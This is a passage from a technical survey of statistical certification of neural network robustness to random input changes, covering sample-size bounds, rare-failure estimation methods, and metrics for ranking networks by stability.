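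Far fewer are enough if every run keeps the label. Here ε is the violation rate we are willing to tolerate. If the true rate were higher, a single run would keep the label with probability below 1 − ε, and all N runs would do so with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. That is at most α if

N ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε)

With the same numbers, 688 runs are enough. For ε = 10⁻⁶, it takes about 6.9 million.

Neither formula depends on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so 688 runs are enough for nine coordinates or 150,528, although each run takes longer on a bigger network. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of runs. Lowering ε has a greater effect, because the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε even when no run fails.

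Requiring no failures is also strict. A network with a violation rate of 0.001, a tenth of the limit, has about a 50 percent chance of failing at least once in 688 runs. We can avoid this by deciding beforehand to allow up to five failures in 1,650 runs. The guarantee is the same, and this network would pass 99 percent of the time.

### Using the smallest margin

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, check the margin between the original label and one other label, and issue a certificate if it never falls below zero in N runs. Their theorem asks for

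N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + 1)

This comes to 1,582 runs for ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001. That number comes from a general result about optimisation with random constraints, but the simpler argument above shows that 688 runs are enough.

They then searched for the largest noise that passed the test on networks for handwritten digits. The noise changes every pixel by a random amount up to a limit, and the table shows that limit for ε = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵:

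| Hidden layers | Worst-case proof | PROVEN | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 |

On the largest network, random sampling certified stability under noise 44 times as large as PROVEN did. This gap grows with network depth because sampling avoids PROVEN's linear bounds. Sampling took nine minutes on the largest network, compared with about one for PROVEN.

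These figures somewhat overstate the networks' stability. Each certificate rules out a change to only one randomly chosen label, so the output could still change to another. The search also tests several noise levels, and each test has a chance α of error, though at α = 10⁻⁵ this hardly matters. The theorem holds for any perturbation distribution, including random flips.

### Stopping when the result looks good

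The formulas require us to choose N in advance. If we instead keep sampling until the estimate looks good enough, we give luck many chances to produce a false certificate. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid whenever we stop. After N runs, the estimate is within

√( (0.6 ln(log₁.₁ N + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / N )

of the true rate, except with probability at most α. For 10,000 runs and α = 0.001, this margin of error is 0.029, compared with 0.019 for an N chosen in advance.

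In return, easy cases finish early. The tests covered changes such as rotation and blurring, and allowed a violation rate of 5 percent with α = 10⁻¹⁰. On four networks for ImageNet photographs, the average number of runs per image ranged from 2,420 to 9,950, depending on the network and the type of change.

### Sampling explanations

Jin and colleagues use sampling to estimate the stability rate of an explanation. This involves one particular perturbation distribution, which only reveals up to r hidden features and never changes a visible one. Their Stability Certification Algorithm has three steps:

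1. Pick a number j from 0 to r, with probability proportional to the number of ways to reveal j hidden features.
2. Reveal j of them at random and run the classifier.
3. Repeat this N times and report the share of runs that kept the label.

Only the first two steps depend on the type of change. To certify stability under random flips, we can flip coordinates there instead.

Two theorems give the sample sizes derived above. Jin and colleagues call an estimate within ε a certificate of soft stability, and they call a set of runs with no failures a certificate of hard stability. The second name is misleading, because hard stability means that no permitted change alters the label. Their images have 196 patches. Each explanation shows 49 of them and hides 147, so there are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two more. With α = 0.1, 150 runs without a failure show only that at most 1.5 percent of these,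 or about 165, change the label.

The experiments used 150 runs, the number needed for ε = α = 0.1. They tested three image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Five methods chose the visible features, one of them at random. On images, the other four all had higher stability rates than random choice, and two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, had the highest. On tweets, the differences were less clear.

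Jin and colleagues compared their results with an earlier method, MuS, which smooths the classifier by keeping each feature with probability λ and averaging the scores. MuS can certify at most 1/(2λ) added features, which is two for λ = 0.25, and accuracy falls as λ gets smaller. Sampling gave useful bounds for much larger r without smoothing the classifier. The larger r is partly due to a weaker guarantee, because sampling allows exceptions while MuS covers every possible addition.

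The largest values of r are also less demanding than they look. There are far more ways to reveal about 74 of the 147 hidden patches than to reveal 100, so at r = 100 the algorithm usually reveals between 60 and 90, almost exactly as if it tossed a fair coin for each patch.

### Why mild masking helps

Hiding features at random and averaging the scores can also raise the stability rate, even when λ is at least 0.5, where MuS certifies at most one added feature. To explain this, Jin and colleagues write the classifier's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. A term counts only if all the features in its set are visible. When masking keeps each feature with probability λ, a term with three features remains with probability λ³, so at λ = 0.8 its average contribution falls to about half.

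Revealing features adds terms to the score, and masking reduces each of these terms to at most λ times its previous size. The score therefore moves less and is less likely to cross the decision boundary. If the score moves by at most Q on average before masking, and γ is its distance from the boundary, masking raises the lower bound on the stability rate from 1 − Q/γ to 1 − λQ/γ. For example, if Q/γ is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the bound rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

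The published proof has a gap because it counts only terms whose features are all newly revealed. Suppose the score is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both visible, and 0 otherwise. If feature 1 is already visible, revealing feature 2 changes the score by 1, but the formula in the proof gives 0. Including the missing terms in Q repairs the argument, since masking shrinks them too.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem keeps γ fixed, although masking also changes the score of the original explanation and can bring the boundary closer. The theorem also shows only that masking raises a lower bound on the stability rate, so the true rate could still fall. The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Masking generally improved stability on 200 images and 200 tweets, most clearly for two convolutional networks. Accuracy fell more gradually for transformers, probably because their training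 already includes random masking.

### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling is too slow for failures as rare as one in a billion. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use multilevel splitting, which looks for inputs that come progressively closer to failing. They measure how close an input is to failing by subtracting the original label's score from the highest other score. The label changes when this difference, here called the danger score, rises above zero.

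1. Draw 10,000 random altered inputs and calculate their danger scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10 percent of them reach. The chance of reaching it is then about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90 percent and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. This spreads the copies out over the inputs that reach the level.
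5. Set a higher level in the same way and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Multiplying the shares from all the rounds gives the violation rate. Nine rounds at 10 percent each give a rate of one in a billion. With 1,000 steps per copy, each round takes 10 million runs, so nine rounds take about 90 million. Plain sampling would need billions of runs for a good estimate. If exactly k coordinates are changed at random, a small step could restore one changed coordinate and change another instead.

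If no failures exist, the level never reaches zero. The program therefore stops and reports zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. An exact verifier had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172 and took about three seconds per property. Plain sampling missed 8 of them, even with 10 billion draws, and took about three minutes per property. Both methods correctly reported zero for the other 328 properties.

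On a network with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two methods. Splitting needed more steps per round for colour photographs than for handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values.

A failure found this way is a real counterexample, but the estimated rate is not a certificate. The theory assumes that the copies spread out perfectly at every level, which a limited number of steps can't ensure. Anderson and Sojoudi criticise the method for lacking this guarantee. Splitting also depends on the danger score rising before the label changes. If a network fails only on one exact pattern of flips and its scores are normal everywhere else, the intermediate levels won't lead the copies to it.

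### Assuming a bell curve

Levy and Katz (2021) try to estimate how often rare failures occur using about 1,000 runs in *RoMA*. They record the highest score that any wrong label gets in each run, fit a normal distribution to these scores and calculate how often a score should exceed a limit. In their worked example, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A limit of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a stability rate of about 96 percent. This rate counts a run as stable even if the label changes, as long as the new label's score is below the limit.

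The scores are often not normally distributed. On a network for colour photographs, they passed a standard normality test for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. When the test fails, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution more normal, and repeats the test. If that fails too, RoMA returns "Fail" instead of a rate. It produced a rate for 82 percent of cases in one experiment and 90 percent in another. In the latter experiment, the average violation rate was 2.9 percent for cats and 0.6 percent for trucks.

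Passing the normality test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from a normal curve, although Levy and Katz argue that the test makes the results sound. The highest of 1,000 normal values is usually a little more than three standard deviations above the mean. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the aviation limit per operating hour that they cite as a model, corresponds to six standard deviations. The runs contain almost no information about scores that far out, so the estimate at that distance comes from the assumed curve. RoMA also gives no α, so its output is an estimate rather than a statistical certificate.

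### From one input to many

So far, every guarantee concerns a single input. To cover a population, we have to draw the inputs at random as well. For example, to show that at most 1 percent of inputs have a violation rate above 1 percent, with α = 0.001, we can draw 689 inputs, run 688 altered copies of each and require every label to stay the same. This takes about 474,000 runs.

We need fewer runs of the network if we have more inputs to test. If more than 1% of inputs were unstable, meaning that more than 1% of their randomly altered copies change label, then a random copy of a random input would change label with probability above 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If we test one altered copy of each of about 69,000 random inputs and no label changes, we can rule this out with 99.9% confidence. We don't need to know the inputs' correct labels.

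In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) use one sample of inputs to support many such claims. For each sampled input, they record the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Their local check therefore looks for the worst change instead of drawing random ones.

The claims have the form "few inputs with confidence at least κ have a changed label within distance ρ". For each pair of κ and ρ, the exceptions form a region on a graph of distance against confidence. A sample is an ε-net if it contains a point from every such region whose probability is at least ε. If the sample is an ε-net, any region without a sampled point has probability below ε, for all pairs of κ and ρ at once.

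A random sample of N inputs is an ε-net, except with probability at most α, if

N ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · ( ln(1/α) + 2 ln(2N) − ln(1 − e^(−Nε/8)) )

The 2 in front of ln(2N) is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated the regions are. The graph always has two axes, so the sample size doesn't depend on the input size or the network.

For ε = 10⁻⁴, Blohm and colleagues needed 989,534 inputs. They split the total error probability of 0.01 equally between the ε-net and the estimate of how common high confidence is. Covering a single pair κ and ρ, fixed in advance, would take about 53,000 inputs, so covering all pairs at once takes about 19 times as many. For ε = 0.0025, they needed 31,635 inputs.

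The larger sample limits exceptions to 1 percent of the inputs that reach a given confidence level, provided at least 1 percent of all inputs reach it. For the smaller sample, both figures are 5 percent. Results on separate test images agreed with the guarantees in 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters.

Some of the 19 disagreements probably arose because Blohm and colleagues did not have a million independent images, so they added random noise to a smaller set. Their theorem implies that the limit of 1 percent can rise to 12 percent if the sampled distribution gives some event a probability that is wrong by 0.001, and that an error of 0.005 removes the guarantee.

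The guarantees also depend on the local check. Most trials measured distance with an attack, which can miss closer changes, so their guarantees cover only changes the attack can find. The other trials used a verifier that proves a lower bound on the distance.

### Does this count as formal verification?

Researchers disagree about what to call these results. Anderson and Sojoudi say they give formal guarantees, and so do Levy and Katz. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) objects that sampling can't provide deterministic guarantees. The argument for counting a sampling result as verification has five parts:

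1. We know the perturbation distribution.
2. The runs use independent draws from it.
3. If the violation rate at this input were above ε, the test would pass with probability at most α.
4. We can make α small enough to ignore.
5. The claim concerns only this input, so we don't need to know how other inputs behave.

The third statement is a theorem, so the dispute is about the others.

The best argument for certifying by random sampling is that we already accept small chances of error in proofs by computer. Cryptographers rely on randomized tests to decide whether large numbers are prime. More than half of the tools in the 2026 verification contest had an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. By contrast, 2,750 runs without a failure are enough for ε = 0.01 and α = 10⁻¹², and the program that counts them can be a few lines long. If the property being certified is a probability, an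 answer that is wrong once in a trillion tests seems at least as trustworthy as one from a complicated verifier.

The best argument against calling a passed test a certificate is that α describes the test, not the particular network. A mathematical proof can be checked by anyone and is valid however its author found it, but a record of 688 successful runs is convincing only if we know how the developer produced it. If a network's violation rate is just above 1 percent, a developer who repeats the test 1,000 times with α = 0.001 has a 63 percent chance of passing at least once, and could report only that pass. The draws also usually come from a deterministic pseudorandom generator, so someone who knows its starting value could build a network that behaves well on exactly those inputs.

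An independent tester can largely solve these problems by fixing N in advance and choosing the starting value after the developer hands over the network. To certify many inputs, the tester also has to lower α. At α = 0.001, a million certificates could include 1,000 false ones. Keeping the chance of even one false certificate to 0.001 requires α = 10⁻⁹ for each certificate, which takes 2,062 runs per input instead of 688.

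The perturbation distribution is usually the weakest part of the argument. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) assume that this distribution is known or modelled well enough, which may not be true of real faults. A proved probability bound depends on the same assumption, so this weakness is no reason to prefer such a bound over sampling.

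The ISO/IEC criterion for a classifier allows no exceptions, so sampling can't meet it, however small α is. If the criterion is instead a stability rate that lets up to, say, 1 percent of random changes alter the output, a well-run test leaves less doubt about the network than about the choice of distribution, and replacing the test with a proof would add little confidence. The case for a proof is much stronger when the limit is one in a billion, because sampling would then take about 7 billion runs for each input.

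## Metrics for ranking networks by stability

Each certificate covers only one input, so a developer choosing between two networks also needs a metric, a number that summarises how stable a network is over many inputs. Researchers have proposed several metrics, and different metrics can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### Robustness levels

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, call an input k-robust if its flip distance, the smallest number of flips that changes its label, is k. The share of inputs at each k gives a profile of the network, and the average k over all 2ⁿ inputs gives a single score.

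We can find the average without working out each flip distance separately. We start with the set of all inputs that have label 1 and remove the level 1 inputs, which are those that a single flip would take out of the set. Applying the same rule to the remaining set removes level 2, and so on. In the majority vote of nine, the set starts with 256 inputs and shrinks to 130, 46, 10 and 1. An input at level k belongs to k of these sets, so the average level is (256 + 130 + 46 + 10 + 1)/256, or 1.73. Inputs with label 0 have the same average by symmetry.

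Listing the sets is impossible for larger networks, so Shi and colleagues store them as logical circuits, which are related to decision diagrams. They proved that computing the average is PP-hard, and they used very small networks, with two convolutional layers and one output unit. Two of these networks tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. They have the same design and differ only in the random seed used for training:

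| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average level, all 2²⁵⁶ inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest level | 27 | 13 |
| Average level, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

According to Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, the highest levels mean that some input to Net 1 keeps its label unless at least 27 pixels change, while flipping 13 well-chosen pixels is enough to change Net 2's label for any input.

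Almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs look like static rather than digits, so a ranking over all inputs may not hold for real images. Net 1 is still ahead on real images (last row of the table), but its average level there is only 1.7 times Net 2's, compared with 3.3 times over all inputs.

Some of Net 1's lead in average level also comes from assigning nearly all static to one digit, which doesn't help it read digits. Harper's theorem, a result about sets of bit strings, implies that a function of 256 bits can't have an average level above about 7 if it outputs both labels equally often. To reach 11.77, Net 1 must give the same label to at least 90 percent of all inputs.

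### Flip distance and stability rate can disagree

The average level counts the flips an adversary needs. It doesn't show how many different sets of flips would work, which is what matters when the flips are random. We can see the difference by comparing the majority vote with a network that copies its first coordinate and ignores the other eight. The stability rates here are averages over all inputs, with independent flips at rate q:

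| | Majority of nine | Copy of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip distance | 1.73 | 1 |
| Stability rate, q = 0.01 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Stability rate, q = 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.900 |

The majority vote ranks above the copying network on flip distance but below it on stability rate. About half of the majority vote's inputs are at level 1. These inputs have four or five ones, and any one of five flips changes the label. The copying network is at level 1 on every input, but only one flip changes its label.

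The ranking of networks by stability rate can depend on q. Suppose nine sensors all read 0. One network raises an alarm if at least two sensors read 1, and another raises it if the first sensor does. At q = 0.01, the two-sensor network stays silent with probability 0.997 and the one-sensor network with probability 0.99. At q = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.77 for the two-sensor network and 0.90 for the one-sensor network. The order reverses at about q = 0.03. Plotting the stability rate against q shows where the order changes, and sampling can estimate each point on the curve.

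The ranking also depends on which coordinates are likely to fail. If all nine coordinates flip with probability 0.031, the copying network has an average stability rate of 0.97 and the majority vote 0.93. If the first coordinate instead flips with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.01, the average fault rate is unchanged, but the copying network's stability rate drops to 0.80 while the majority vote's stays above 0.92. Flip distances are the same in both cases because they don't depend on a perturbation distribution. This makes them easier to compare between papers, but they don't reflect known fault rates.

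### Robust accuracy and critical perturbation sizes

Most published rankings use robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly however an adversary changes them within a limit r. Usually the adversary can change every coordinate at once, each by at most r, so r limits the size of the changes but not the fraction of coordinates changed.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object that someone has to choose r in advance, often without good grounds. They also point out that two networks can have the same robust accuracy even if most inputs to one fail just beyond r and most inputs to the other remain robust well beyond it.

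Another approach is to find each input's critical perturbation size, the largest r at which the label provably holds. This is the counterpart of the flip distance for changes of limited size. A binary search over 200 values of r finds it to within 0.002, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each step calls a verifier. The distribution of critical sizes over many inputs gives the robust accuracy at every r.

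They applied this to 12 ordinary digit classifiers, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. The ranking of two of the networks reverses as r grows. At r = 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, the first network is robust on 100 percent of its correctly classified training images and the second on 93 percent. At r = 0.04, the first is robust on 49 percent and the second on 66 percent.

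The search is slow, taking an average of 3.5 hours of processor time per image even on these simple networks. On networks for colour photographs and traffic signs, the verifier often ran out of time, which left wide gaps between the largest size it could prove safe and the smallest it could prove harmful.

The distribution also shows that stability depends partly on the input and partly on the network. Bosman and colleagues compared how different networks rank the same images from least to most stable. The average rank correlation was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 1 would mean the same order. A list of one network's least stable inputs is therefore only a rough guide to another's.

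### One number from the distribution

The simplest summary is the mean critical size, but a few very stable inputs can raise the mean while many others fail easily. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) proposes a low quantile instead. The user picks a tolerated share of inputs γ, such as 5 percent. The robustness margin is the γ-quantile of critical size over correctly classified inputs, so only that share of them has a smaller critical size.

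The reason for this choice is that engineers are more used to setting an acceptable failure share than a perturbation size. That seems right, but a margin of 0.02 still means little until someone decides whether real disturbances are larger than that.

We can compute a confidence interval for the margin without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution of critical sizes. For 200 images and γ = 0.05, the interval runs from the 5th smallest critical size to the 17th smallest. Each image's critical size falls below the true margin with probability 0.05, so the number of images below it follows a binomial distribution, and the interval contains the margin with probability of at least 95 percent.

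A narrower interval is possible if the logarithms of the critical sizes follow a normal distribution. In tests on three digit classifiers, this assumption cut the number of images needed to tell the better of two networks from about 200 to 100. Bosman and colleagues found no significant departure from such a distribution for 11 of their 12 networks. But with about 100 images per network, only about five lie below the margin, so the test is weak evidence about the part of the distribution that matters. Most of the networks they trained against attacks did not fit the assumption, so the wider interval is safer for those.

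The same quantile would work for the number of changed coordinates. With γ = 0.05, it would be the largest k for which at least 95 percent of inputs keep their label under any k changes. For the majority vote of nine, this is 0, because a single change can flip the label of about half of all inputs.

### Error curves under random noise

When a network predicts a number instead of a label, its output rarely stays exactly the same after its inputs change. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure how much the prediction error grows. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs many times, compute the mean squared error over the whole data set each time, and take the 95th percentile of these errors. They then divide it by the error on clean inputs and plot the ratio against the noise level to get a robustness curve. At a noise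 level of 1, the noise is as large as the usual spread of each input.

The method treats the network as a black box, so it takes little compute and works for any architecture. It adds noise to each numerical value with probability q, so q is the expected fraction of these values that change. For a digit classifier, the noise level at which the error doubles falls from 0.46 at q = 0.25 to 0.15 at q = 1.

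To compare data sets, Levene and Harris fit an S-shaped curve to each set of results and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Their overall index is the average share of the noise range over which one rescaled curve lies below the others, so a higher index should mean a more robust network. These are the results at q = 1, with the errors at noise level 1 calculated from the fitted curves:

| Data set | Inputs | Noise level at which the error doubles | Error at noise level 1, relative to clean inputs | Index |
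|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 1 | 0.05 | 94 times | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination by country | 1 | 0.07 | 52 times | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 30 | 0.30 | 5.2 times | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 28 | above 1 | 1.9 times | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.15 | 29 times | 0.17 |

The index ranks the network for cancer deaths first, although that network's error doubles at the lowest noise level and ends up 94 times as large. Rescaling removes the height of the curve, so the index measures only how late most of the error growth occurs as noise increases, and for this network it occurs late. The index is therefore a poor way to choose a network, and the unscaled curves are much more informative.

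Even the unscaled curves need careful reading, because they divide by the clean error. For classifiers, Levene and Harris use the Brier score, which compares the predicted class probabilities with the true class. The heart disease network's score starts at 0.106 and reaches about 0.21 at noise level 1. A program that always answered "fifty-fifty" would score 0.25, so the network's error could grow only about 2.4-fold before its answers became worthless. The breast cancer network's error grows by a larger factor, from 0.020 to about 0.11, but it is still only about half the heart disease network's error at the same noise level.

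### The share of alteration levels with acceptable accuracy

Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from disturbances that could really occur when someone captures an image. The user picks a type of alteration, a range of plausible levels and a minimum accuracy. The score is the share of the range over which accuracy stays at or above the minimum. With a minimum of 80 percent, two networks scored as follows:

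| Alteration | Handwritten digits | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 43.8% |
| Compression | 4.6% | 100% |
| Blur | 0.1% | 73.7% |
| Brightness | 0.1% | 57.3% |
| Zoom | 65.9% | 100% |
| Vertical or horizontal shift | 100% | 100% |

The digit network appears perfectly stable under noise but almost entirely unstable under blur, where it passed at only one of the 1,024 levels tested. A single figure therefore can't summarize its stability unless the type of alteration is also given.

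Testing all 1,024 noise levels on 1,000 digit images took 27 hours. To save time, Arcaini and colleagues measure accuracy at both ends of an interval and assume that the accuracy curve between them stays within two parabolas. If either parabola crosses the minimum accuracy, they measure the midpoint and repeat this on both halves. For noise, this took 34 levels and 54 minutes, and the scores were always within 2 percentage points of the full results. The parabolas also give an upper limit on the error, but the limit failed in one case because the true curve left the region between them.

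The score depends strongly on the range of disturbance levels. A network that becomes unacceptable at level 0.5 scores 50 percent on a range from 0 to 1 and 25 percent on a range from 0 to 2. The score also counts all levels in the range equally, even if small disturbances are far more common than large ones. We could apply the method to the changed fraction q by putting q on the horizontal axis. It would then make more sense to weight each q by how often it occurs than to count a 40 percent loss of sensors as much as a 1 percent loss.

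### Class stability

Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, wanted a stability metric that works for functions whose output jumps. The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast an output can change, so it is infinite for any classifier that switches label within a connected set of inputs. It therefore can't distinguish a classifier with one clean boundary from one whose labels change everywhere.

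Liu and Hansen's class stability is the distance from each input to the nearest input with another label, integrated over the whole domain. On the interval from −1 to 1, a function whose label changes only at 0 scores 1. A function that gives every rational number one label and every irrational number the other, with the labels swapped for negative numbers, scores 0. Class stability is essentially a continuous version of the average flip distance, except that Liu and Hansen don't divide by the volume of the domain.

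Moving the step from 0 to −0.5 raises the score from 1 to 1.25, because most points are now further from the boundary. Liu and Hansen consider this sensible, since fewer points are close to the instability. But moving the step to −0.9 raises the score further, to 1.81, even if the correct boundary is at 0. As with Net 1, a network can score well by giving nearly everything the same label.

The metric's main use so far is in a proof. Liu and Hansen showed that for any measurable classification function on a closed and bounded domain, there is a network that disagrees with it only on a set of arbitrarily small volume and whose class stability is nearly as high or higher. The proof uses a version of the metric that ignores isolated exceptions. They leave open whether a program can find such a network, and they don't use the metric to rank trained networks. Ranking them would require the distance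 to the boundary throughout the input space, which is much harder to get than the distance at 100 images.

### What a constant network scores

A network that always answers "3" is perfectly stable and useless. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, it would get these scores:

| Metric | Score of the constant network |
|---|---|
| Average flip distance | infinite |
| Stability rate | 1 at every q |
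| Robust accuracy, counting wrong labels as failures | 10% at every r |
| Robustness margin | unlimited |
| Levene and Harris's curve | 1 at every noise level |
| Share of levels with at least 80% accuracy | 0 |
| Class stability | highest possible |

Only robust accuracy and the share of acceptable levels reveal the problem, because they compare the output with the correct label. A common variant of robust accuracy leaves out misclassified inputs and therefore does not reveal it. The constant network would score 100 percent on this variant, because it classifies every "3" correctly and its output stays the same under any change to the input.

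Comparing with the correct label isn't always enough either. If 90 percent of patients are healthy, a network that always answers "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 90 percent and passes an 80 percent minimum at every level. Calculating the score for each class would reveal this, since the network would get 100 percent for healthy patients and 0 for the rest. Metrics that don't use correct labels can meaningfully rank only networks with similar accuracy, and Shi and colleagues' example shows that even similar accuracy may not rule out a network that does much better on some classes than others.

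### Comparing networks with different numbers of inputs

In the random networks of De Palma and colleagues, the average flip distance grows more slowly than the number of inputs. A network with 10,000 inputs therefore looks three times as stable as one with 784 if we count flips, but only a quarter as stable if we measure the fraction of inputs flipped.

Which metric to use depends on the threat. If an attacker can tamper with only ten sensors, regardless of the total, the count is the right measure. If each sensor fails at a fixed rate q, a larger network will have more failures, and the stability rate at that q already accounts for this. Neither the count nor the fraction predicts the stability rate well.

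Class stability scores aren't comparable unless they are divided by the volume of the input space. On inputs between −1 and 1, a classifier that uses only the sign of its first input scores 1 if it has no other inputs. Each extra input that it ignores doubles the score, to 512 with ten inputs, although the classifier is no more stable.

### One network or a whole design

Developers often want to choose a design to train rather than a finished network. Ranking individual networks can mislead them because the training seed has a large effect on the certified share. When Le and Cao trained ten networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points, although accuracy varied by only 0.2.

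The digit classifiers had a standard deviation of 29 points, so comparing the averages of ten networks of each design leaves a margin of error of about 25 points at 95 percent confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 260 networks of each design, or about 43 if they varied as little as the Mars networks. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness and found no confidence intervals. A comparison of one network per design can't rule out that such improvements were luck, although the seed may matter less for networks trained specifically for certification.

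Part of the variation comes from using a fixed perturbation size. The average certified share for the digit networks fell from 82 percent at r = 0.006 to 22 percent at r = 0.008, so a difference of about 0.001 in critical size is enough to move the share by 29 points. The seeds may therefore change the critical sizes by only about 14 percent, and the same networks would look much more alike if compared by robustness margin. The verifier also had only five minutes per question, so it may have failed to certify some stable images.

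Le and Cao then split the 100 test images into halves to see whether the same networks did well on both. For digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so 50 images are enough to rank these particular networks. For Mars, it was as low as 0.31. Fifty images is a small sample, and chance can easily change the order of networks that differ only slightly. A developer can therefore have good evidence that one finished digit network is more stable than another but still not know much about which design is better.

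### Required levels in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the first part of the 24029 series, is a technical report that gives background on assessment methods. It sets no requirements, so its users decide what stability rate a network must reach. In its workflow, assessors first decide how robust the system must be and which metrics to use, and stakeholders can then approve these criteria. The draft standard on statistical methods also relies on a level set in advance.

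This flexibility is reasonable, since a film recommender and an aircraft sensor don't need the same stability rate. But the workflow also allows assessors to change the metrics after a network fails. The majority vote beats the copying network on flip distance and loses on stability rate, so a developer who can change the metric after seeing the results may be able to turn a failure into a pass without changing the network. To prevent this, the assessors should set the metric, the perturbation distribution and the required level before the test, and treat any later change as a new test that needs new samples.
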